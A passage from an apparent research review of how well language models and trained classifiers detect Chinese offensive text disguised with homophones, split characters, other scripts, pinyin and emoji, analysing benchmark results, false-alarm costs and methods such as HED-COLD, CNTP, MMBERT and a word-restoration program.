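| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 98.1 | 91.5 | 95.3 | 94.4 |
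| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 95.2 | 85.4 | 93.1 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 88.2 | 76.9 | 89.4 | 89.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 85.6 | 66.7 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 83.5 | 63.3 | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.0 | 66.7 | 71.2 | 76.1 |
| Intern-S2 Preview | 82.0 | 66.3 | 67.7 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71.2 | 48.0 | 52.0 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 68.1 | 68.8 | 69.8 | 76.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.6 | 60.6 | 50.5 | 59.6 |
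| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.3 | 62.8 | 55.9 | 72.8 |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 51.9 | 43.3 | 57.6 | 52.5 |

Each figure is based on roughly 100 decisions, so small differences mean little. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview made only about two fewer correct decisions on split text, close to what one would hope for from a human reader.

Model size does not explain the ranking. Intern-S1-Pro has about a trillion parameters and kept the fewest decisions on text, while Intern-S2 Preview, from the same developer, has 35 billion and kept many more. DeepSeek V4 Pro is more than five times the size of V4 Flash but scored only two to three points higher. Training seems to matter more, though Google has not published what, if anything, it did specifically to make Gemini so robust.

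OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released stronger models since these tests, so the table does not show how today's best models would do.

### Where the errors arise

SinoGlyphBench requires each model to transcribe the text exactly as it appears, state the message the writer intended, and give the label. The evaluation program compares these with the reference answers in order and records the first mismatch. It allows for small differences by requiring a similarity of 0.85 for the transcription and 0.70 for the intended message.

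By this method, 24.8% of responses went wrong at the reading stage, 12.0% at recovery and 32.8% at judgment, while 30.4% were correct throughout. In one of GPT-5.5's errors, the image contained 体验 ("experience") split into 亻本马佥. The model transcribed this as 1本马金, with the digit 1 in place of the first component and a similar character in place of the last. It then reconstructed the word as 本来 ("originally"), which changed the sense of the sentence and led to the wrong label.

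The percentages depend heavily on the similarity thresholds. Slightly looser or stricter settings move the share of reading errors between 16.7% and 33.8%, and that of judgment errors between 38.9% and 26.5%. Reading errors do not always lead to wrong labels. The models chose the right label for about 45% of altered texts, but only 30.4% were correct at every stage. Some models may have recognized a split character immediately and written the normal one in the transcription, which would count as a mismatch.

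The share of judgment errors is also weak evidence about the effect of the alterations, because the models disagreed with about half of the reference labels even on the original texts. Wang and colleagues do not give a similar breakdown for the originals, which would show how many of these errors the alterations caused. Still, the results for the three stages suggest that many labels would be wrong even if every character were restored correctly.

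### Warnings in the prompt

Wang and colleagues also tried a prompt that warns the model about deliberate disguises and lists common kinds, including homophones, split characters and symbols from other scripts. The prompt raised the share of decisions kept from 83.6% to 84.6% for split characters and from 76.2% to 77.6% for symbols from other scripts, averaged over all strict comparisons with text input.

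One likely reason for the small gain is that the ordinary prompt already includes a note that the text may be noisy or in mixed scripts, and an instruction to give the intended message before the label. The comparison therefore measures only what an explicit warning adds to these instructions. A warning might help more if the prompt were only a question about whether the text is offensive. A warning also cannot supply knowledge that the model lacks, such as which character カロ resembles, and it does not address disagreements about the label.

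The warning helped some models a great deal when both parts of the text were altered. It raised the share of decisions that Intern-S1-Pro kept on split text from 51.9% to 75.8%, and the share that GPT-5.4 mini kept on cross-script text from 48.0% to 64.6%. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62.8% to 58.1% on cross-script text. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview could improve very little because it already kept nearly all its decisions without the warning.

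For the two Intern models, the team also tested a prompt that added examples of altered characters to the warning. With both parts altered, the models kept 72.4% of their decisions on split text with this prompt, 78.0% with the warning alone, and 67.0% with the ordinary prompt. The examples may have drawn attention to a few patterns and away from others, but a test of two models cannot establish this.

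### Showing the text as an image

Images helped with cross-script substitution and hurt with splitting. For the ten models that accept both kinds of input, the results in the table above average out as follows:

| Alteration | Text | Image |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | 76.5% | 70.2% |
| Cross-script substitution | 67.0% | 74.1% |

When カロ is entered as text, the model receives two Japanese characters whose numeric codes are unrelated to that of 加, but the resemblance is visible in an image. People also seem to rely on this resemblance. When annotators compared 200 pairs of altered texts, they preferred the cross-script version in 148 cases and the split version in 20.

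Splitting is different because 力 and 口 are themselves Chinese characters. Dictionaries and web pages often describe a character by naming its parts, so a model may well have learned from text that 力 and 口 together make 加. When the input is an image, the model may also misread a part before combining them, as GPT-5.5 did with 体验. Wang and colleagues offer a similar explanation, but neither explanation has been tested directly.

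The font also affected the results. When the prompt included the warning and both parts were altered, switching the images from a plain font to one with serifs lowered the two Intern models' results on cross-script text from 76.5% to 63.3%. In another combination of prompt and alteration, the same switch raised them by almost eight percentage points. A filter that converted all text to images would therefore remove some errors and introduce others. Using both text and images might combine their strengths, but SinoGlyphBench does not test this.

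### A dialogue classifier that barely changed

In *Calling the Bluff*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier called BRACE to detect harmful chat dialogues. It builds on an ordinary language model and learns to identify the topic, suspicious phrases, severity and type of harm, in that order. It has no component for the shape or sound of characters.

On a sample of 500 dialogues, the F1 score for detecting harm changed as follows:

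| Alteration | F1 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.8 | – |
| Homophones and look-alikes | 86.9 | +1.1 |
| Half of the content words in pinyin | 85.7 | −0.1 |
| Half of the words in English | 85.4 | −0.4 |
| 30% of characters deleted | 77.6 | −8.2 |

Several features of this experiment make it much easier than the other tests, which may explain why its result seems to contradict theirs. Only 47% of the full collection is Chinese, and replacing Chinese characters cannot affect an English dialogue. If the sample has the same mixture, the homophone test covers about 235 dialogues. The program also did not target the words that mattered most to the classifier. Yu and colleagues report a 6% success rate for TextFooler, which does target those words but replaces them with synonyms rather than homophones.

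The F1 score also leaves little room to fall. About 60% of the dialogues in the collection are harmful, so a classifier that called every dialogue harmful would score

$$F_1=\frac{2\times 0.602}{1+0.602}\approx 0.75,$$

or 75 out of 100. Even with 30% of the characters missing, BRACE is only slightly above this level. The classifier was also trained on dialogues from the same sources as the test, and may have learned to recognise typical topics and styles that survive a few wrong characters.

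Longer context may also explain the difference, though this is still a hypothesis. A dialogue usually contains several clues to its subject, so a classifier can miss an altered word and still rely on the other clues, whereas a short comment may depend on a single word. This is consistent with the gains from context in HomoP-CN and the extra damage in SinoGlyphBench when both the decisive words and the background were altered.

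Other evidence suggests the opposite. Yu and colleagues wrote 60 pairs of dialogues. Both dialogues in a pair ended with the same message, but the earlier messages made one harmful and the other harmless. For example, one speaker might endorse a remark that another only reports. Versions of the classifier given the full dialogues classified both correctly in at most two of the 60 pairs, and called 55% to 72% of the harmless dialogues harmful. They evidently made poor use of context to work out what a speaker meant. They could still have benefited from repeated clues to the topic, since using those clues requires much less understanding.

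Longer text may also help an attacker who can query the model, as it did with Argot. If longer context protects a model, it may do so only against random errors or disguises confined to a few words. Yu and colleagues did not test the effect of length directly, which would mean putting the same sentence, altered and unaltered, into conversations of different lengths and comparing the results.

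## Training large models on disguised Chinese, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 and 2026, several teams trained language models on altered Chinese to see whether they would catch more disguised messages. Detection rose, sometimes to nearly 100%. But a model can score high either by learning what the altered characters stand for or by learning that strange characters usually mean abuse, in which case it will also flag jokes and typing errors. Most of the tests can't fully show which of these a model has learned.

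### How HED-COLD links altered words to their originals

Wu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Chinese Offensive Language Detection with Homophonic Perturbation*, altered 10,000 sentences from COLD, a collection of Chinese posts about race, gender and region. They called the result HED-COLD. About half of its sentences are harmless, so altered characters alone do not reveal the label. They made the sentences in four steps:

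1. Following Hu and colleagues' simulated keyboard, they collected up to three wrong suggestions for each word from Google's Chinese keyboard program, using both pinyin and Wubi, which encodes a character's components. For example, 较育 can replace 教育 (*jiào yù*, "education").
2. A program put these replacements into the sentences.
3. A second program rearranged some sentences without changing their meaning, for instance by moving a clause.
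4. A language model compared each new sentence with its original and discarded pairs with a similarity below 0.6. People then checked a tenth of the remaining pairs and found that about 96% had kept their meaning and tone.

Wu and colleagues added 7,000 of the altered sentences to COLD's 25,726 original training sentences and kept 3,000 for testing. They call their method "homophone-aware pretraining", but it is fine-tuning on labelled text. The model first receives an original sentence, judges whether it is offensive and states what it means. It then receives the altered version, and training pushes it towards the same judgment and meaning. Finally, an added layer reduces the answer to 0 (harmless) or 1 (offensive).

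The model receives no pinyin or pictures, so it has to infer the link between spelling, sound and meaning from pairs such as 教育 and 较育, which occur in matching sentences with the same answer. With enough pairs, it might learn the general rule that a character can stand for another with the same sound, or it might only memorise particular replacements.

To save memory, Wu and colleagues used LoRA, a method that leaves a model's original values $W$ unchanged and trains two narrow matrices, $B$ and $A$, alongside them:

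$$W'=W+\frac{32}{8}\,BA.$$

The 8 is the width of the narrow matrices, and the 32 is a scaling factor. If $W$ has 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, it contains 4 million values, while $B$ and $A$ together contain 32,000. Training took 3,000 steps of 16 examples each, about one and a half passes through the data.

### What the altered sentences added

The table shows accuracy averaged over five runs. "COLD" means training on the original sentences only, and "both" means training on the original and altered sentences.

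| Model | Clean test: COLD | Clean test: both | Altered test: COLD | Altered test: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 56.3% | 82.1% | 52.4% | 84.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.5% | 82.7% | 72.3% | 85.8% |
| BERT | 81.5% | 82.2% | 80.7% | 82.8% |
| Chinese RoBERTa | 82.4% | 83.8% | 81.4% | 83.7% |

The two Qwen models improved greatly, but they had started far below BERT, a much smaller model. Trained on COLD alone, Qwen2.5-3B flagged almost everything as offensive. After the new training, its accuracy on clean text rose by 26 points, which learning about homophones can hardly explain. The new training seems mostly to have taught the Qwen models the basic task of detecting offensive text. BERT and RoBERTa had already learned that task properly, and they gained only about two points on altered text.

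The ablations with Qwen2.5-7B support this reading. Without the homophone replacements, the method still reached 80.2% on altered text, so nearly three fifths of the 13.5-point improvement did not depend on homophones. Leaving out the rearranged sentences lowered the score to 82.1%. Leaving out the similarity filter lowered it most, to 74.9%, probably because some sentences had lost their meaning but kept their labels. Wu and colleagues did not test the effect of training for longer on ordinary text alone.

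The paper emphasises that Qwen2.5-7B's F1 score on altered text rose from 65.3 to 87.6. These two scores probably measure different things. Precision is the share of a model's alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of the class that it finds. Together with accuracy, they determine how large a share $s$ of the test belongs to the class being counted:

$$s=\frac{1-\text{accuracy}}{1-2\times\text{recall}+\text{recall}/\text{precision}}.$$

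For Qwen2.5-7B, this gives 40% before the new training and 60% after it. The most likely explanation is that the first score counts offensive sentences and the second counts harmless ones. If so, the share of altered offensive sentences the model caught rose from about 66% to 88%, and the share of altered harmless ones it flagged fell from about 24% to 16%. These improvements are smaller than the F1 scores suggest, and they remain uncertain because neither 40% nor 60% matches the test set as described, in which 51% of the sentences are offensive.

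ToxiCloakCN provides a more independent test, since a different program altered its sentences. Training on HED-COLD raised the F1 score on ToxiCloakCN's homophone version from 62.4 to 72.5 for Qwen2.5-7B, from 59.9 to 70.2 for LLaMA-3-8B and from 54.7 to 71.8 for Mistral. Scores on the original sentences rose by only 0.4 to 2.2 points. The baseline scores of three of the six models are identical to those Xiao and colleagues published, so Wu and colleagues may have copied them instead of training those models again under the same conditions.

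After the training, all six models scored slightly higher on the altered sentences than on the originals. Altering a sentence should not make it easier to judge, so the models may have partly treated the alterations as a sign of offence. In one error that fits this explanation, a harmless sentence about which faces people in East Asia find attractive contained two altered words, and a model called it offensive.

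### CNTP's eight kinds of alteration

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, covered more kinds of disguise in a collection called CNTP. Its eight methods follow three strategies:

- Shape: look-alike characters, character splitting and traditional characters.
- Sound: the first letters of the pinyin, the full pinyin and homophones.
- Meaning: shuffled characters and emoji.

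Yang and colleagues took 2,533 toxic sentences from ToxiCN, on which ToxiCloakCN is also based. GPT-4o-mini marked the toxic words, and a program altered them by each of the eight methods, changing about 28% of a sentence's characters on average. Four native speakers rated the results for readability, and the team discarded any sentence that scored below 3 out of 5, leaving 20,087 altered sentences. Their collection also includes 2,696 unaltered harmless sentences.

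Nine models then looked for toxic content. The table shows the percentage of toxic sentences that each found with a Chinese prompt.

| Model | Unaltered | Average of the eight methods | Homophones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-turbo | 90.6 | 85.6 | 68.1 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 90.6 | 78.9 | 60.7 |
| GLM-4-Air | 89.5 | 73.7 | 53.2 |
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 72.6 | 49.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.9 | 70.3 | 53.5 |
| o3-mini | 91.8 | 70.1 | 48.6 |
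| GPT-4o-mini | 85.5 | 67.0 | 44.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 72.5 | 60.0 | 45.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.1 | 59.5 | 39.0 |

The average drop ranged from 5 points for Qwen-turbo to almost 24 for DeepSeek-V3. Homophones were the hardest alteration for eight of the nine models. Most models did worse with an English prompt, and GPT-4o's average fell to 44.3%.

GPT-4o found 93.7% of the toxic sentences whose toxic words were in traditional characters, but only 81.3% of the unaltered ones. The model can read both scripts, so the switch should have made little difference. Perhaps the mixture of scripts made the sentences look suspicious, or drew attention to the toxic words. A test with harmless sentences in mixed scripts could have settled this.

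### Ten examples and 30% false alarms

Yang and colleagues then tried to improve detection with a small number of examples, focusing on splitting, pinyin initials and emoji. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 10, 20 or 40 examples from CNTP. They also tried putting ten examples of each alteration in the prompt without fine-tuning the model.

Another prompt instructed GPT-4o-mini to look for signs of toxicity, then restore any altered words, and then judge the restored sentence. The prompt also listed common disguises and included worked examples.

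The cost of finding more harmful texts depends on how many harmless ones there are. If $h$ is the share of all texts that are harmful and disguised, $\Delta D$ the rise in the share of these that the model finds, and $\Delta E$ the rise in the share of harmless texts that it flags, then

$$\text{extra false alarms per extra harmful text found}=\frac{1-h}{h}\times\frac{\Delta E}{\Delta D}.$$

The next table applies this to GPT-4o-mini, averaging detection over the three alterations. The last two columns show how many extra false alarms come with each extra harmful text found, first when half the texts are harmful and then when 1% are.

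| Method | Harmful texts found | Harmless texts flagged | Cost at 50% harmful | Cost at 1% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 61.0% | 2.7% | – | – |
| Examples in the prompt | 89.3% | 4.0% | 0.05 | 4.5 |
| Prompt to restore, then judge | 94.9% | 3.2% | 0.01 | 1.3 |
| Fine-tuning on 10 examples | 97.3% | 30.6% | 0.77 | 76 |
| Fine-tuning on 20 examples | 97.9% | 32.8% | 0.82 | 81 |
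| Fine-tuning on 40 examples | 98.4% | 31.3% | 0.76 | 76 |

If a service received 10,000 texts, 100 of them harmful and disguised, GPT-4o-mini with the ordinary prompt would find 61 of the 100 and wrongly flag about 270 harmless texts. After fine-tuning on ten examples, it would find 97 and wrongly flag about 3,030. Each of the 36 extra harmful texts found would bring about 76 more false alarms, too many for any service to use the filter to remove posts automatically.

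The model had evidently not learned to interpret the disguised text. Native speakers checked its explanations and found that after fine-tuning it misunderstood 74% of the split characters, 63% of the pinyin initials and 43% of the emoji. These percentages seem to come from only about 20 to 30 texts per alteration. In one case, the fine-tuned model flagged a comment admiring someone who runs five kilometres a day, apparently because the comment contained emoji and a joke about broken legs.

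The training data may explain the over-flagging. Yang and colleagues do not say how many of the fine-tuning examples were harmless. If few or none were, answering "toxic" more often would have been the easiest way to fit them. Training was also limited to three passes over the data with a batch size of 16, so a set of ten examples probably updated the model's weights only about three times. That could be enough to make the model answer "toxic" more often, but it is hardly enough to teach it to read disguised Chinese.

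Putting examples in the prompt added far fewer false alarms. It raised DeepSeek-V3's detection rate from 52% to 82% and its false alarm rate only from 2.2% to 2.5%. The prompt to restore altered words and then judge the text worked best for GPT-4o-mini and also reduced misunderstandings, to 48% for split characters and 13% for emoji. Asking for step-by-step reasoning had made results worse on PCR-ToxiCN, but those prompts had not told the models to restore altered words first. People also wrote PCR-ToxiCN's disguises, so the improvement on CNTP might not carry over.

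All these false alarm rates come from tests on unaltered harmless text. A model that has learned to associate odd characters with harm would probably flag harmless text containing them even more often. People write this way for many reasons. The reviewers in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* used coded language to complain about food. Wang and colleagues warn against treating unusual writing itself as a sign of harm, since it can also come from dialect or creative typography.

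### MMBERT's experts for text, speech and images

*MMBERT* (Xue, Dou and colleagues, 2025) gives a model the sound and shape of a text more directly. A text-to-speech program reads the text aloud, and another draws each word as a picture. An encoder from a speech recognition system turns the recording into vectors, and an encoder from an image model does the same for the pictures. Small networks called aligners then convert these vectors into the form that BERT uses for text.

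All the vectors enter a modified BERT together. In each layer, attention lets them exchange information, so a written character can draw on its sound. Next come three "experts", small networks specialising in text, speech and images. A router decides how much weight each one gets. If $x$ is a vector, $E_i(x)$ the output of expert $i$, and $f_i(x)$ the router's score for that expert, the result is

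$$\sum_{i}P_i(x)\,E_i(x),\qquad P_i(x)=\frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_m e^{f_m(x)}}.$$

With scores of 1 for text, 2 for speech and 0 for images, the weights are about 24%, 67% and 9%. ChineseBERT, by contrast, combines shape, sound and meaning the same way for every sentence.

Adding untrained experts to BERT all at once makes training unstable and can spoil what BERT already knows. Xue and colleagues therefore trained the system in three stages:

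1. They trained the aligners to match BERT's own text vectors. For altered text, the speech and image vectors had to match the vectors of the *unaltered* original, which taught the aligners to undo the disguise.
2. They trained each expert separately on labelled hate speech, with the same final classifier for all three.
3. They combined the experts, added the router and trained everything together.

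The last stage includes a small penalty for relying too much on one expert. If $p_i$ is the share of sequences that go mainly to expert $i$, and $f_i$ now stands for that expert's average weight, the penalty is proportional to $3\sum_i p_i f_i$. This expression equals 1 when the three experts are used equally and 3 when only one is used. Leaving out either of the first two stages lowered accuracy, and leaving out both made the model overfit quickly.

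The table compares accuracy after each model was fine-tuned on part of the collection used to test it. ToxiCloakCN is the altered collection.

| Model | ToxiCloakCN | ToxiCN | COLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 80.6% | 87.8% | 81.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.1% | 86.8% | 79.6% |
| ChineseBERT | 86.3% | 90.8% | 82.4% |
| MMBERT, text and images | 87.7% | 88.9% | 82.7% |
| MMBERT, text and speech | 91.2% | 90.1% | 83.1% |
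| MMBERT, complete | 94.3% | 93.3% | 84.2% |

MMBERT beats ChineseBERT by eight points on altered text and by about two on the other collections. The altered test set has only about 460 sentences, but eight points is still 37 of them, too many to attribute to chance. Accuracy is a safer measure than F1 here because some of the paper's F1 scores are higher than both the precision and the recall they should be calculated from, which is impossible.

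Speech helped more than images, as expected with a collection altered with homophones and emoji but not look-alikes. The router also gave more weight to the speech expert for homophones and to the image expert for emoji. It's less clear that MMBERT needs audio, because a computer voice generated it from the text, so it contains little that pinyin does not. ChineseBERT already uses pinyin, but it didn't have MMBERT's first training stage, which matches altered text with originals. That stage may account for much of the difference between the two models, as contrastive learning did for RoCBert. Xue and colleagues did not give ChineseBERT the same training or try MMBERT with pinyin instead of speech.

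Their results also suggest that HED-COLD's baselines were weak. Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on COLD reached 79.6% in their tests but only 73.5% in those by Wu and colleagues, although the two teams may have split the dataset differently.

MMBERT has about 297 million parameters, far fewer than the Qwen models. It takes 6.3 milliseconds per text, compared with 3.5 for BERT, but these times seem to exclude generating the speech.

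### Restoring the words before judging them

*Breaking the Cloak!* instead restores disguised words without training, using its homophone graph, a list of abusive words and a language model. Since it outputs readable text, a moderator can check what it changed.

Ma and colleagues tested the program on ToxiCloakCN with a list of 387 words and on altered COLD sentences with a list of 115. They first removed disguised spellings from the lists by hand, so that the program would restore a word to its plain form. The table shows F1 scores for restoring whole sentences, for which a system must correct every altered character and leave all others alone. Simple-CSC is a spelling corrector based on a large language model.

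| Method | ToxiCloakCN | COLD |
|---|---|---|
| Replace every match | 2.8 | 64.0 |
| GPT-4o with a prompt | 16.0 | 29.5 |
| Simple-CSC | 41.3 | 57.4 |
| *Breaking the Cloak!* with BERT | 58.5 | 82.6 |
| *Breaking the Cloak!* with Baichuan2-7B | 70.0 | 88.5 |

On ToxiCloakCN, 9.7% of the program's changes were correct when it replaced every match, compared with 90.4% when Baichuan2-7B filtered the matches by context. But filtering also reduced the share of altered characters restored from 77.8% to 64.1%.

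The remaining errors matter more than those of an ordinary spelling corrector because this program's wrong changes usually put an abusive word into a text that had none, and a classifier would then be likely to flag the text. Of the characters it should have left alone, the program changed about one in 540 with the filter and nearly one in five without it.

The newer Qwen3.5-7B scored 66.7 on ToxiCloakCN, below the older Baichuan2-7B. A much larger graph, covering almost 21,000 characters, did not help either, scoring 68.4. The method can handle look-alike characters if its graph links characters by shape. When Ma and colleagues replaced the homophone graph with one of this kind, the method handled 94.9% of sentences correctly in a test with look-alikes.

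The program cannot restore a word missing from its list. The published scores give little indication of how often that would happen on a real platform, where new insults would keep appearing. Ma and colleagues disguised the COLD sentences by altering the same 115 words that they gave to the program, and the words disguised in ToxiCloakCN came from the list that Ma and colleagues later cleaned up. They expect the list to go out of date much faster than the graph, since pronunciations change slowly.

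TextShield's repair model needed no such list, but it had to be trained on millions of altered sentences. The prompt by Yang and colleagues needs neither the list nor this training, and relies on what the language model has already learned. Ma and colleagues measured only how well their program restores text, so it is unknown how much the program would help a classifier or how many harmless posts the two together would flag.

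### Comparing the tests

None of these studies gives a separate score for disguises that people wrote. ToxiCN and COLD consist of real posts, and some of these contain disguised words, but the results do not distinguish them from the rest. The studies also differ in two other respects that affect how far their results can be trusted:

| Study | Did the same rules alter training and test text? | Was harmless text altered too? |
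|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Yes for HED-COLD, no for ToxiCloakCN | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues, fine-tuning | Yes | Not in the test for false alarms |
| Xue and colleagues | Yes | Yes |
| Ma and colleagues | No training, but the test words were on the program's list | Yes, but only restoration was scored |

PCR-ToxiCN, with its 250 harmless comments, would have filled part of the gap, but none of these teams used it.

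No training study from 2026 appears to meet all three conditions either: different rules for training and testing, disguises written by people, and altered harmless text. Kang, Lu and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Harder to Defend*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B separately on each of five Chinese collections, with equal amounts of training, and tested each version on all five. Every test had 1,000 toxic and 500 harmless texts, so a model that labelled every text toxic would score 66.7%.

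The version trained on CNTP scored 97.6% on CNTP but only 70.4% to 77.3% on the other four collections, so its high score reflected familiarity with CNTP more than a general ability to recognise toxic Chinese. The version trained on ToxiCN scored 96.5% on CNTP, although its training data contained none of CNTP's artificial alterations, and a version trained on COLD scored 50.9%. Since CNTP consists of altered ToxiCN sentences, familiar topics and phrases may have helped more than practice with altered characters. Kang and colleagues removed direct overlaps between training and test texts, but their check may have missed altered copies of training sentences.

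Training on a mixture of all five collections raised average accuracy to 90.8%, and training on computer-generated toxic text raised it to 92.0%. In the second case, the harmless training texts came from the public collections, apparently without added alterations. The model could therefore have learned to associate strange characters with toxicity. Kang and colleagues do not report false alarms separately.

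A result from another field suggests that adding altered harmless text to the training data may not be enough to prevent false alarms. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested programs that detect prompt injection, meaning text with instructions intended to take control of a language model. These programs often flag harmless requests that mention security. Adding 419 such requests to the training data almost eliminated false alarms on similar requests, but hardly reduced them on 872 from outside sources. Varying the number of added examples between 100 and 419 did not solve the problem. A Chinese filter whose harmless examples all came from one program might likewise keep flagging the jokes and mistakes that people actually write.
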